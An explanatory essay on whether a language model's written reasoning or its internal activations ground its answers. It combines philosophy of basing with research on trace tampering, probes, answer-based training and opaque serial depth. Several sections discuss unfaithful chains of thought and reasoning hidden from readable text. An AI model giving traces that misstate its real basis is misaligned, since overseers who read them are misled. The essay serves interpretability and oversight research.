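# Whether a Language Model's Internal Processes or Reasoning Traces Ground Its Answers

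## What a ground is, and how a language model produces an answer

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Many current models write out their working before they answer. Researchers can read and alter the numbers a model computes as it writes. People disagree about whether the answer rests on either the written working or these internal computations. Some hold that its grounds lie entirely outside the model.

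Someone asks a model for 17 × 24. The model writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408" and then correctly answers 408. The disagreement is about what that answer is based on.

That could be a question about the cause of the answer, meaning anything that would have changed the answer if it had been different. The digits in the question are a cause, since the model would have given a different answer to 17 × 25. The written 340 and 68 may also be causes, or the model may already have been set to answer 408 before it wrote either of them.

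The question could also be about the answer's basis, meaning the consideration on which the model gave the answer, as opposed to one that was merely available or that it cited afterwards. The notion comes from the theory of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002) defines it through the reason for which someone holds a belief, and philosophers dispute whether that takes a causal link, a further belief about the reason, or both. Suppose two pupils hand in the same correct working for 17 × 24, but one added 340 and 68 while the other copied 408 from a neighbour and then filled in the lines above it. Both have a good reason for the belief on the page, which *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* calls propositional justification. Only the first pupil's belief is based on that reason, which the paper calls doxastic justification.

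Finally, justification for the person who receives the answer is whatever entitles them to accept 408, however the model produced it. They can get it by checking the answer on a calculator, or by noticing that 24 is 20 + 4, which means the two partial products add up to the right total whether or not the model used them.

A model's written working does not always produce its answer. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with problems much like 17 × 24. Three small open models multiplied two-digit numbers by writing two partial products and then their sum. The researchers changed a partial product by up to nine in either direction and let the model continue. For 17 × 24, the 68 might become 71, and a model that was adding the written numbers would then arrive at 411. If it still wrote 408, the written 68 had not produced the total. The researchers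 used these outcomes to train a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of case from the model's internal numbers alone. For Qwen3-8B, the sum was coherent and came from the written partial products in 58.4% of test cases, while another 23.6% had a coherent sum that came from something else.

Hong and colleagues describe that 23.6% as direct recall, which is more than the test can show. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, analyzed a model that had learned to multiply without writing any steps, and found that it stored partial products internally and retrieved them when needed. So a model that ignores the 68 on the page may have computed 68 internally. A model that detected the planted error and gave the right total would also be counted as "recall". The test can show whether the total follows the written numbers, but not what produced the total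 when it doesn't.

### From text to the next token

One needs to know roughly how a language model runs to see how its answer could bypass the reasoning written above it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models share.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token in the model's vocabulary has its own list of numbers, and that list passes up through a stack of layers. A layer does two things at each position in the text. Its attention block gathers information from that position and the earlier ones, and its feed-forward block transforms what has collected there. Both add their results to the running list, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

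h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the list at one position after layer ℓ. The numbers a network computes in this way are called its activations. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers at each position, so it has about 131,000 activations per token, even counting only the running list after each layer.

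After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. This single run of the network is called a forward pass. The program picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. By the time the model writes the 4 of 408, it has done this for every token of the working.

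The procedure does not record who wrote a token. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) gives the example of a model whose most probable continuation of "The cat" is "sat". If the program always takes the most probable token, starting it from "The cat" or from "The cat sat" yields the same text. Likewise, a 340 that an experimenter types into the working has the same effect as one that the model produced, so experimenters can alter the working and observe the result.

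*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam et al., 2025) argues that when a model writes "aha", no sudden realisation lies behind the word, because the next forward pass differs from the last only in having one more token to read. The paper is right that the model keeps no private memory apart from what it can compute from the text. But attention reads the activations at earlier positions, which can hold far more information than the words there convey. When a model multiplying 17 by 24 reaches "total", it can draw on the written 340 and 68, on the original numbers, and on anything its layers have already computed above those tokens, possibly including 408. The written working is therefore only one route from question to answer, and the model's fixed number of layers limits how far it can get by the others.

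### Training by reward for the answer

A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. The makers of reasoning models, which produce long stretches of working before they answer, add a further stage that rewards correct final answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model under training (R1-Zero) produced 16 attempts. A simple rule gave each attempt a reward for a correct answer, plus a reward for putting its working between the prescribed markers. The training procedure then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

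advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

and adjusted the model to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

Suppose 12 of 16 attempts at 17 × 24 end in 408, and all 16 use the markers correctly, so they differ in score only by the answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about +0.58, and each wrong one about −1.73. A right attempt gets the same +0.58 whether its working is flawless, includes an error such as 17 × 20 = 350, or is irrelevant text. Nothing in this process compares the working with the model's computation. The reward still shapes the working, because training makes every token of a successful attempt more likely, but this effect depends only on how often that kind of working comes before a right answer.

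DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9% this way, but its working was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, the company added thousands of examples of conversational, human-style working. It also added a reward based on the share of words in the right language, and accepted that this slightly reduced performance. These changes made the working easier to read, but not necessarily a more accurate account of the model's internal processes.

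Rewarding only a model's final answer doesn't require it to use its working, but might still lead it to do so. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting the working short at each token, forcing an immediate answer, and checking how much the probability of the model's final answer had changed. They trained a small model on 40 tasks with answer-based rewards. On 19 of them, the answer depended less on the working after training than before, probably because the model didn't need it. On tasks where dependence ended up low, the model could learn about as well without writing any working. Where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, dependence reliably increased. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a task in which the model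 must follow a chain of links to its end and cannot get there in one step. On that task, rewarding the answer alone produces step-by-step working, given the right training data. These results suggest that answer-based training makes a model rely on its working when it needs to, and 17 × 24 may be too easy for a capable model to need it.

Trainers can also directly reward a model when its written working matches what the classifier detects inside it. When Hong and colleagues did this, some multiplication cases that hadn't matched began to match. In those cases, tampering with the partial products changed the output 72% of the time after training, up from 29% before.

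### Faithful, plausible and complete

The text a model writes before its final answer is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Users often see a summary of the trace instead. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, and a summary is further removed from the model's computation than the trace is.

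*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that people tend to confuse: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to human readers, and faithfulness, which is how correctly it represents what the model relied on to reach its answer. The trace for 17 × 24 is plausible to anyone who remembers long multiplication, but it is faithful only if the model used those partial products. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because they would already need to know how the model worked, and then they would have no use for the explanation. They also expect faithfulness to come in degrees. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers rely on indirect tests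 that make different assumptions and can disagree.

An explanation is complete when it leaves out nothing that mattered to the answer. If the user had written "my brother says it's 408", and the model had relied on both the remark and the partial products, the same trace would be faithful as far as it went, but incomplete because it omits the remark. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI Reasoning* against confusing faithfulness with completeness, since a trace can help produce an answer without listing every influence on it.

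Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call a trace faithful only if it is also sound reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues treat soundness separately and call it validity. Their usage is cleaner, because a trace can accurately describe a bad argument that the model relied on. A correct answer doesn't guarantee a valid trace either. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models only on valid traces for synthetic word problems, where a program can check every step. On problems harder than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those traces had no grammar or arithmetic errors but used the wrong quantity somewhere, such as one that happened to have the same value as the right one.

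Since reading a trace can't establish that it is faithful, researchers also look inside the model. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. Hong and colleagues' probe was right in 83% to 91% of held-out cases, depending on the setting. A probe that detects 408 in the activations before the model has written "340" would show that the number was already there, but not that the model went on to use it.

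### Where the grounds might lie

On the process view, an answer's grounds are in the process that produced it, either in the trace or in the activations. The grounds for 408 are 340 and 68 if the model got it from them, and something else if it didn't. Nwadike and colleagues come close to this view when they argue that tests of reasoning should examine the steps as well as the final answer.

The practice view places the grounds outside the model, in shared norms, checking or track record. The support for 408 is then the arithmetic that any competent person would accept, or a calculator, or the model's past success with similar problems. Qwen3-8B got 76.3% of the two-digit multiplications right in the test by Hong and colleagues, and a user can judge from that figure how far to trust its next answer without a theory of how it works internally. In Quanta Magazine, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI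 similarly finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do than why. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replies that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust these systems even in fields where they can't verify the result.

AI researchers also use "grounding" for a different problem, which is linking words to things in the world, such as "manatee" to manatees. Even if a model had fully solved that problem, we would still not know what its answer of 408 is based on.

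The kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the question:

- Conceptual argument can settle what it would take for a model to answer on a basis, though not whether a given model does.
- The theory of computation can show which problems a model cannot solve without writing steps down.
- Altering a trace tests whether the answer depends on what the model wrote.
- Planting a known cause, such as a hint, tests whether the trace mentions it.
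- Probes show what information the activations hold, and when.
- Changing the activations tests whether the model uses that information.
- Audits of released models show how often trace and behaviour disagree outside the laboratory.
- Checks and track records can justify accepting an answer while leaving its cause and basis unknown.

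## Causes, reasons and what it takes to answer on a basis

Someone who explains how they got 408 may be retracing the steps they took, or showing steps that would lead anyone to that answer. Ludwig Wittgenstein drew this distinction in the Blue Book, notes he dictated to his Cambridge students in 1933–34. He imagines showing someone a colour sample, calling it "red", and later telling them to paint a red patch. When he asks why they painted this colour, they point to the sample. If they copied the sample, they are describing the steps they actually took. But if they painted the patch automatically and only afterwards held the sample against it to show that the two match, they are describing steps that lead to the patch by accepted rules, which Wittgenstein calls a justification post hoc.

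A post-hoc justification can be good, since the patch does match the sample. Correct working can likewise justify the answer 408, even if the model wrote it after the answer was fixed.

Wittgenstein also separates a process that merely accords with a rule from one that involves the rule. A pupil who has to square 1, 2, 3 and 4 writes 1, 4, 9, 16. Those results fit the rule of squaring, but they also fit other rules, such as n² + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4), which gives 49 for 5. For Wittgenstein, squaring is involved only if an expression of the rule forms part of the calculation, which can happen on paper or in the head. A reasoning trace could therefore be a model's calculation, and not just a report of one, but only if the model uses what is written. In his chess example, a player looks up each piece in a table of legal moves and then makes one of them. If the player never consults the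 table, it is not involved in the game. Similarly, a written 68 is not involved in an answer that the model reached without using it.

Wittgenstein's *Lectures on Philosophy* (1979), which Alice Ambrose edited from notes of his teaching in 1932–33, contains an example very close to 17 × 24, in which the calculation of 13 × 25 is the justification for the result 325. He adds that it is senseless to speak of finding a reason by experiment. Experiments find causes, and any claim about a cause is a hypothesis, whereas people can usually state their reasons without gathering evidence. If this account were complete, nobody could discover a model's reasons by altering its trace or its activations.

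I think his own example counts against this. Whether the painter copied the sample is a question about what happened, and an experiment could answer it. If someone swapped the sample for a slightly darker one, only a painter who was copying would produce a darker patch. But no experiment can establish that matching the sample is a good reason for choosing the colour, because that depends on the rules for using the word "red".

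### Having a reason and acting for it

Many of Wittgenstein's followers held that reasons explain actions without causing them. On their view, giving a driver's reason for raising his arm redescribes the movement as signalling, which places it in a familiar pattern of rules and purposes. Donald Davidson attacked this view in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963; reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001). Suppose a driver nearing a turn knows that he should signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it. He raises his arm, but he may be waving to a friend. People can therefore have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not perform it for that reason. To explain the difference, Davidson proposes that when people do act for a reason, the reason causes the action.

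Davidson's opponents object that causes require laws, and there is no law that people with a given reason always act on it. He replies that someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. They also object that people know their own reasons directly, which is not how anyone learns about causes. He grants that people usually need no evidence about their reasons, but points out that they can be wrong. A man who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive made him do it.

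Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, holds that several opponents of the causal view have met the challenge. He defends the causal view on other grounds: people often do what they have reason to do, which would be an enormous coincidence if their reasons did not cause their actions. This argument is weaker for a language model's written working. If the partial products a model writes agree with its totals in thousands of multiplications, the agreement is not a coincidence, but the products need not have caused the totals, because an earlier internal calculation could have produced both.

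Davidson himself came to think that causation was not enough. In a 1973 essay, he describes a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief cause the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he does not let go intentionally. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action to be the reasons for it.

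Multiplication can go wrong in the same way. Because 6 × 68 is also 408, a model might read the 68 in its working, recall 408 because 68 and 408 appeared together in its training text, and write down the right total without adding anything. The 68 would be a cause of the answer, but 340 + 68 would not be its basis. A researcher can tell the cases apart with the tampering test that Hong and colleagues used if they check what the new answer is, because a model following an association could write almost anything.

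### What makes a reason the basis of a belief

Beliefs raise the same problem as actions, and the missing link is the basing relation, which connects a belief to the reason for which it is held. Bondy and Carter's *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference* describes Sam, who believes that it will rain today because her weekly horoscope promised rain. The horoscope is a poor reason, but it is still the basis of her belief, so a basis can be bad or even false.

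Not every cause of a belief is a basis for it. *Epistemic Reasons II* gives the case of Jessie, whose brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion is a reason why she has these beliefs, but it isn't her reason for holding them. Similarly, if the random draw that picks a model's next token happened to select the right digit, the draw would be a cause of the answer but not a basis for it.

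The most common accounts say that a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes or sustains it in the right way. Not all of them require the believer to know about the reason. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* gives an example in which a bar's customers come to believe that it sells hot pretzels because of subliminal messages they never notice. Their belief could still be based on those messages. When a model calculates 17 × 24, a causal account would count the 340 and 68 in the trace as the basis for its answer of 408 only if they helped produce it. If they didn't, the basis could instead be partial products stored in the activations, provided the model used them to produce its output.

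Causal accounts inherit the climber's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from Alvin Plantinga: a man sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but nobody would call it his evidence. Philosophers have proposed several repairs:

- Kevin McCain counts only direct causes, which excludes Sylvia because the pain comes in between. It also excludes the earlier steps of an ordinary chain of inference. In a language model, what counts as direct depends on how finely one divides the process. If each layer is a step, only the activations just before the output are direct causes of the 4 in 408, and nothing on the page can be its basis. If each line of working is a step, 340 and 68 qualify.
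- John Turri requires the causing to manifest a cognitive trait, such as a habit of reasoning in a certain pattern. A model would pass if it got from 340 and 68 to 408 by the same process that it uses to add other numbers, whether those numbers are in the trace or the activations.
- *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* holds that the reason must cause the belief because the person believes that it supports the belief. A model would then need some internal state that represents 340 and 68 as adding up to 408, and that state would have to be responsible for the step. The words "so the total is" in a trace might express such a state, but they could also be there because worked examples usually contain them.

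Turri's proposal fits the multiplication case best. It excludes the accidental link between 68 and 408, and researchers can test for it by changing the partial products. Other causal theorists have begun to use dispositions to solve the problem of deviant chains, according to Blake-Turner's survey of work on acting and believing for reasons.

### Lehrer's lawyer

In 1971 Keith Lehrer challenged causal accounts with an example of a belief that seems to rest on a reason that did not cause it. A lawyer is defending a man whom everyone believes guilty of eight murders. The evidence for the first seven is strong. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and he believes, because of a tarot reading, that his client did not commit the eighth. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning, which he sees is correct, showing that his client is innocent of that murder.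 But the crimes are so horrible, and his wish to have found the one killer is so strong, that the reasoning alone could never have convinced him, and he continues to believe in his client's innocence of the eighth murder only because of the cards.

Lehrer thought the reasoning could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, arguing that if the lawyer believes his client is innocent solely because of the cards, he neither knows it nor is justified in believing it. Bondy and Carter argue that the lawyer infers his client's innocence, since he considers the premises and takes them to support the conclusion, and that inferring a conclusion is enough to base a belief on the premises. But they concede that he may lack knowledge because his belief is unsafe, meaning that he could easily have been wrong. If the cards had come out differently, he would presumably have believed the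 opposite.

A model would be in the lawyer's position if it wrote out the partial products correctly but answered 408 only because the user had written "my brother says it's 408". The user could check the working and be justified in accepting the answer, just as a jury could acquit on the lawyer's argument without considering his cards. But the user would be unwise to trust the model next time, because the brother might say 418 and the model might agree. The basis of an answer therefore matters for predicting later answers, even though the working justifies this one regardless.

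Marshall Swain tried to accommodate the lawyer's case with a counterfactual account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains it, a reason can be a basis for a belief without causing it if it would have caused the belief in the absence of the actual cause. If the lawyer still believed in his client's innocence without the cards, his strong desire to think the client guilty would have to be gone too. Without that desire in the way, his reasoning would have sustained the belief. To apply this account to a model, a researcher would have to remove whatever produced 408, such as the brother's remark or a memorized answer, and see whether the model then got 408 from the partial products. A trace could pass this test even if it played no part in producing the original answer, and so could activations that represented 340 and 68 but weren't used to produce it.

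Swain's account counts too much as a basis. Joseph Tolliver gave the example of a physics student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period from it. If she had somehow kept both beliefs without the measurement, her belief about the period would have supported her belief about the length. Swain's account therefore seems to make the period a basis for the length, which is backwards. The pupil who copies 408 from a neighbour and then fills in the working is in much the same position. If the pupil had written the same lines without seeing the neighbour's answer, the pupil could have added them up to get 408. The account would then count the copied answer as based on working that the pupil wrote to fit it.

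### Believing that a reason is good

On doxastic accounts, whether a belief is based on a reason depends on the person's own view of the evidence. In the simplest version, a belief is based on a reason if the person believes that the reason is a good one for holding it. The lawyer's belief easily meets this condition. But so do the beliefs of Ezekiel, a cult member in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, whose leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but that surely doesn't make his belief that there is milk in the fridge based on his belief in God. On Keith Korcz's mixed account, either an appropriate cause or an appropriate belief about the reason is enough. The account excludes Ezekiel's case by requiring that the belief about the reason come from the reason and the belief it supports, not from a cult leader.

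Another objection is that young children seem to reason without having any concept of a reason. Bondy and Carter reply that children ask and answer "why" questions from an early age, which is all the understanding the account needs. A chatbot would easily meet that standard, since it can answer "why" questions at length. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, also lists an account that appeals to what people would say in defence of their beliefs, which a chatbot would meet even more easily. Nearly any model would cite 340 + 68 in defence of 408, including one that had copied the answer from the user's brother. That account therefore can't distinguish a model that worked out the answer from one that copied it, so it can't help us decide whether a trace is faithful.

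Bondy also lists a dispositional account, on which a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or abandon the belief on losing the reason. One could test this on a model by persuading it that 17 × 4 is not 68 and asking for the total again. However, the model might change its answer merely because the user sounded confident. The equivalent test inside the network would be to remove the stored 68 and see whether the model still favours 408.

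All these accounts were written for creatures with beliefs, and Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argued that a bare language model has none. He wrote that it models which words are likely to follow which, and has no access to anything outside the text to check its output against. He was writing about simple question-answering programs and did not rule out that other systems built on a language model could have beliefs. Many current systems can run code or look things up, which gives them some of the access he found missing.

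His argument is most damaging to the doxastic accounts, since they require beliefs about beliefs. The causal accounts need only a small change. One can ask whether 340 and 68 produced the output 408, and did so by addition, without deciding whether the model has beliefs about any of the three numbers. If a basis must involve belief, this gives only something like a basis, but it is still enough to distinguish a model that used its working from one that did not.

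### When people misreport their own reasons

People are also sometimes bad at saying what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson report asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. About 40% of the shoppers picked the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, when chance would have given each pair about 25%. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

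Some of those denials may have been true. Around a quarter of the shoppers would have picked the rightmost pair by chance, so the experiment shows that position influenced some shoppers, but not which ones. But any shopper who said they chose a pair for its better quality was citing a difference that did not exist.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had never made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. This is called choice blindness.

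The experiments partly support the view that it is unfair to expect more of language models than of people. People who misreport their reasons still have reasons, so a model whose trace is unfaithful may still have answered on some basis. But human misreporting does not make an unfaithful trace more informative. If shoppers cannot tell a researcher that position influenced them, the researcher has to move the stockings around to find out, and a model's explanation needs the same kind of check.

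The comparison is also imperfect because Nisbett and Wilson questioned people after they had chosen, which is like asking a model to explain an answer it has already given. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and may help to produce it, so it could be more reliable than a later explanation. Both experiments were also designed to catch people in error, and neither measures how often people are right about their reasons in ordinary life. Self-report is weak evidence where nobody has tested it against behaviour, and we cannot infer a success rate for models from one for people.

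### Do models lack a basing relation?

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that language models systematically lack proper basing relations, because they can act correctly without explaining correctly, and vice versa. He tested models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, on two kinds of technical work. At each step the model read measurements, wrote a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose a change, and saw the result. In one task it tried to speed up ten small numerical programs by giving hints to the compiler, the software that turns code into machine instructions. In the other it adjusted the training settings of a small image-recognition network.

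| Task | Changes that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Adjusting training settings | 60% | 90% |

In the programming task, the model often succeeded for reasons other than those it gave. It proposed to speed up one program by reducing cache misses, which occur when a processor fails to find data in its fastest memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%. In the training task, the model usually identified the problem correctly but was less often able to fix it. In one case, it correctly attributed unstable learning to a change of training method and limited the size of the network's updates, a step called gradient clipping. The network's error on held-out data then rose from 0.77 to 1.17. Chacón Sartori concludes that the "because of" relation between explanation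 and action fails in both tasks.

The figures don't establish that. A false explanation can still be the basis of an action, just as Sam's horoscope can be the basis of her belief about the rain. The model may have chosen its compiler hint because the hint is a standard way to reduce cache misses, and have been wrong about why it worked. If anything, the evidence from the training task suggests that the model acted on its diagnosis, since gradient clipping is a common remedy for the instability it had diagnosed. A doctor who prescribes the usual drug for a correctly diagnosed illness has acted on the diagnosis even if the patient gets worse.

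Part of the disagreement is over the word "basing". Chacón Sartori requires correct actions to result from correct understanding. By that standard, an action that follows from a mistaken explanation is never properly based, and neither is one that fails. This may be a sensible requirement for *understanding*, but it is much stricter than the basing relation in the philosophical literature, which allows an action to be based on a bad reason or a plan that fails.

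Even on his stricter standard, the result covers only the cases in which something went wrong. If both percentages for the training task count the same steps, at least 50% of those steps combined a correct explanation with a successful change, because 60% and 90% add up to 150%. For the programming task, the minimum overlap is 13%. The data don't show whether the explanation led to the action in those cases. Chacón Sartori acknowledges that two tasks can show that such a dissociation is possible, but not how common it is. When the models reasoned at greater length, the share of cases showing the dissociation fell from 50% to 20%, although their results did not improve.

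He also argues from a test that varied how much history the model could see. 33.3% of its changes to the programs succeeded when it saw the last five steps, but only 20% did when it saw ten. He reasons that more evidence should have helped if the model were basing its choices on the accumulated evidence. But the effect differed widely between programs, and people also make worse decisions when they take account of more noise. The drop in performance also suggests that the extra history had some influence on the model's choices.

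To find out whether the model acted on its explanation, a researcher would have to change the explanation. The model wrote its hypothesis before choosing a hint, so the researcher could replace "cache misses" with a different bottleneck and see whether the model chose a hint suited to the new one. If it kept choosing the same hint regardless of the hypothesis, that would be evidence that the written explanation was not the basis for its choice, even if the explanation was true and the program ran faster.

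## What the architecture forces into the written trace

On some problems, a language model has to use what it writes because it cannot otherwise carry out enough steps in sequence. Inside a transformer, a result can move up through the layers and forward along the text, but never back down. The model can return a result from the top layer to the first only by writing a token, which the next forward pass takes as input.

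Suppose a model has 32 layers and uses four of them for each step of arithmetic. If each step depends on the previous result, the model can do eight steps before it has to write something down, and then another eight. A written token can also carry far fewer bits than the model's activations can hold. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so each token can carry at most 18 bits. The activations passed from layer to layer at one position are 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits.

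The limit applies only to steps that must be done one after another. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can compute 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 in the same layers and then add them, so the architecture does not force it to write either number. Even a task that looks very long may need few sequential steps. If someone hides a ball under one of five cups and shuffles the cups 1,000 times, most people would follow the ball one shuffle at a time, which takes 1,000 steps. But a team could combine each pair of neighbouring shuffles into one, leaving 500, then combine those in pairs, and so on. With enough people working at once, this takes only ten rounds.

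### What a trace adds in theory

Computer scientists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A problem is in the class TC0 if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any length, with the number of gates growing no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Multiplication, for example, is in TC0.

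According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a trace in TC0, assuming a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. *Let Me Think!* (2025) concludes from this that such a model probably cannot tell directly whether two points in a large network are connected. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if precision also stays constant as the text grows, such models can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class that allows no MAJORITY gates. The cup game is provably outside AC0. Most experts think it is outside TC0 too, but this is unproven.

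Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the length of its trace. Let CoT(t) be the problems that some transformer can solve by writing t tokens on an input of length n. Let TIME(t) and SPACE(t) be the problems that a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps or with about t cells of memory. Then

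TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

"The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought" constructs a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, using each token of the trace to carry out one step. If the trace can be as long as the input, a transformer can therefore track cups through any number of shuffles. If the trace can grow as any power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those a computer can solve in polynomial time.

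The left side assumes that attention spreads evenly over the positions with the highest scores and skips the current one, and that the model uses a slightly more general normalisation step than usual. The right side holds without these idealisations. Both sides allow numerical precision to grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

A very short trace adds almost nothing. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer stays inside TC0 if its trace grows only as log n. With a vocabulary of v tokens, the number of possible traces of length c·log₂ n is

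v^(c·log₂ n) = n^(c·log₂ v)

which is only a power of n. A circuit can try all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. With two possible tokens and log₂ n places, for instance, there are just n traces to try.

All these theorems concern inputs that grow without limit and the best possible weights. They show that a model with a fixed number of layers must eventually fail on some problems, but not at what input length, and training may never produce the weights that the proofs construct. Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on four tasks. A single layer was enough for the simplest version of modular addition, which is in TC0, even without a trace. Experts believe the other three tasks, combining permutations, repeatedly squaring a number and evaluating a circuit, are inherently serial. On these, models without a trace needed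 a great many layers or failed altogether, while models with a trace succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

### Opaque serial depth

The theorems do not show how far a particular model can get between one token and the next. To put a number on this, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computing steps that a model can make without passing through readable text. They start with the depth of a network f that has S parameters:

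Depth(f) = min over circuits C computing f of (max over paths P in C of the length of P)

Each gate in C either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The number of gates must be at most polynomial in S, because otherwise a table listing the output for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit.

The next step is to mark some points in the computation as interpretable, usually the tokens. For each marked point u, let f_u be the computation that leads to it from the marked points before it. Then

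opaque serial depth = max over u of Depth(f_u)

For an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of one forward pass on the longest text it can handle.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the counting with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All four neurons do this in parallel, so the layer contributes 2 steps.
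- In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them up in pairs (2 steps) and applies a ReLU (1 step), for a total of 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them up (2 steps), for a total of 3.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Using the same method on Google's Gemma 3 models gives these upper bounds, where T is the length of the text in tokens:

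| Model | Formula | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the text adds only 8 steps to the smallest model's bound, because attention can add up numbers from many positions in pairs.

The bound of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B is the depth of one circuit that the researchers could write down, since finding the shallowest circuit for a network of this size is probably intractable. Their automatic calculator, which misses some shortcuts, gives 5,728 for the same model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gets 1,954 by allowing more powerful gates and running more operations in parallel. The bound depends on the circuit and the gates allowed, so it is not a count of the model's hidden reasoning steps.

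Even the exact minimum would measure only how much hidden reasoning is possible. Gemma 3 1B uses the same layers to continue "The cat" with "sat" as it does for hard arithmetic. Many of the steps also have little to do with reasoning. Redwood Research found that a normalisation procedure contributes 12,200 steps to the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model. Each run of the procedure handles just 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned.

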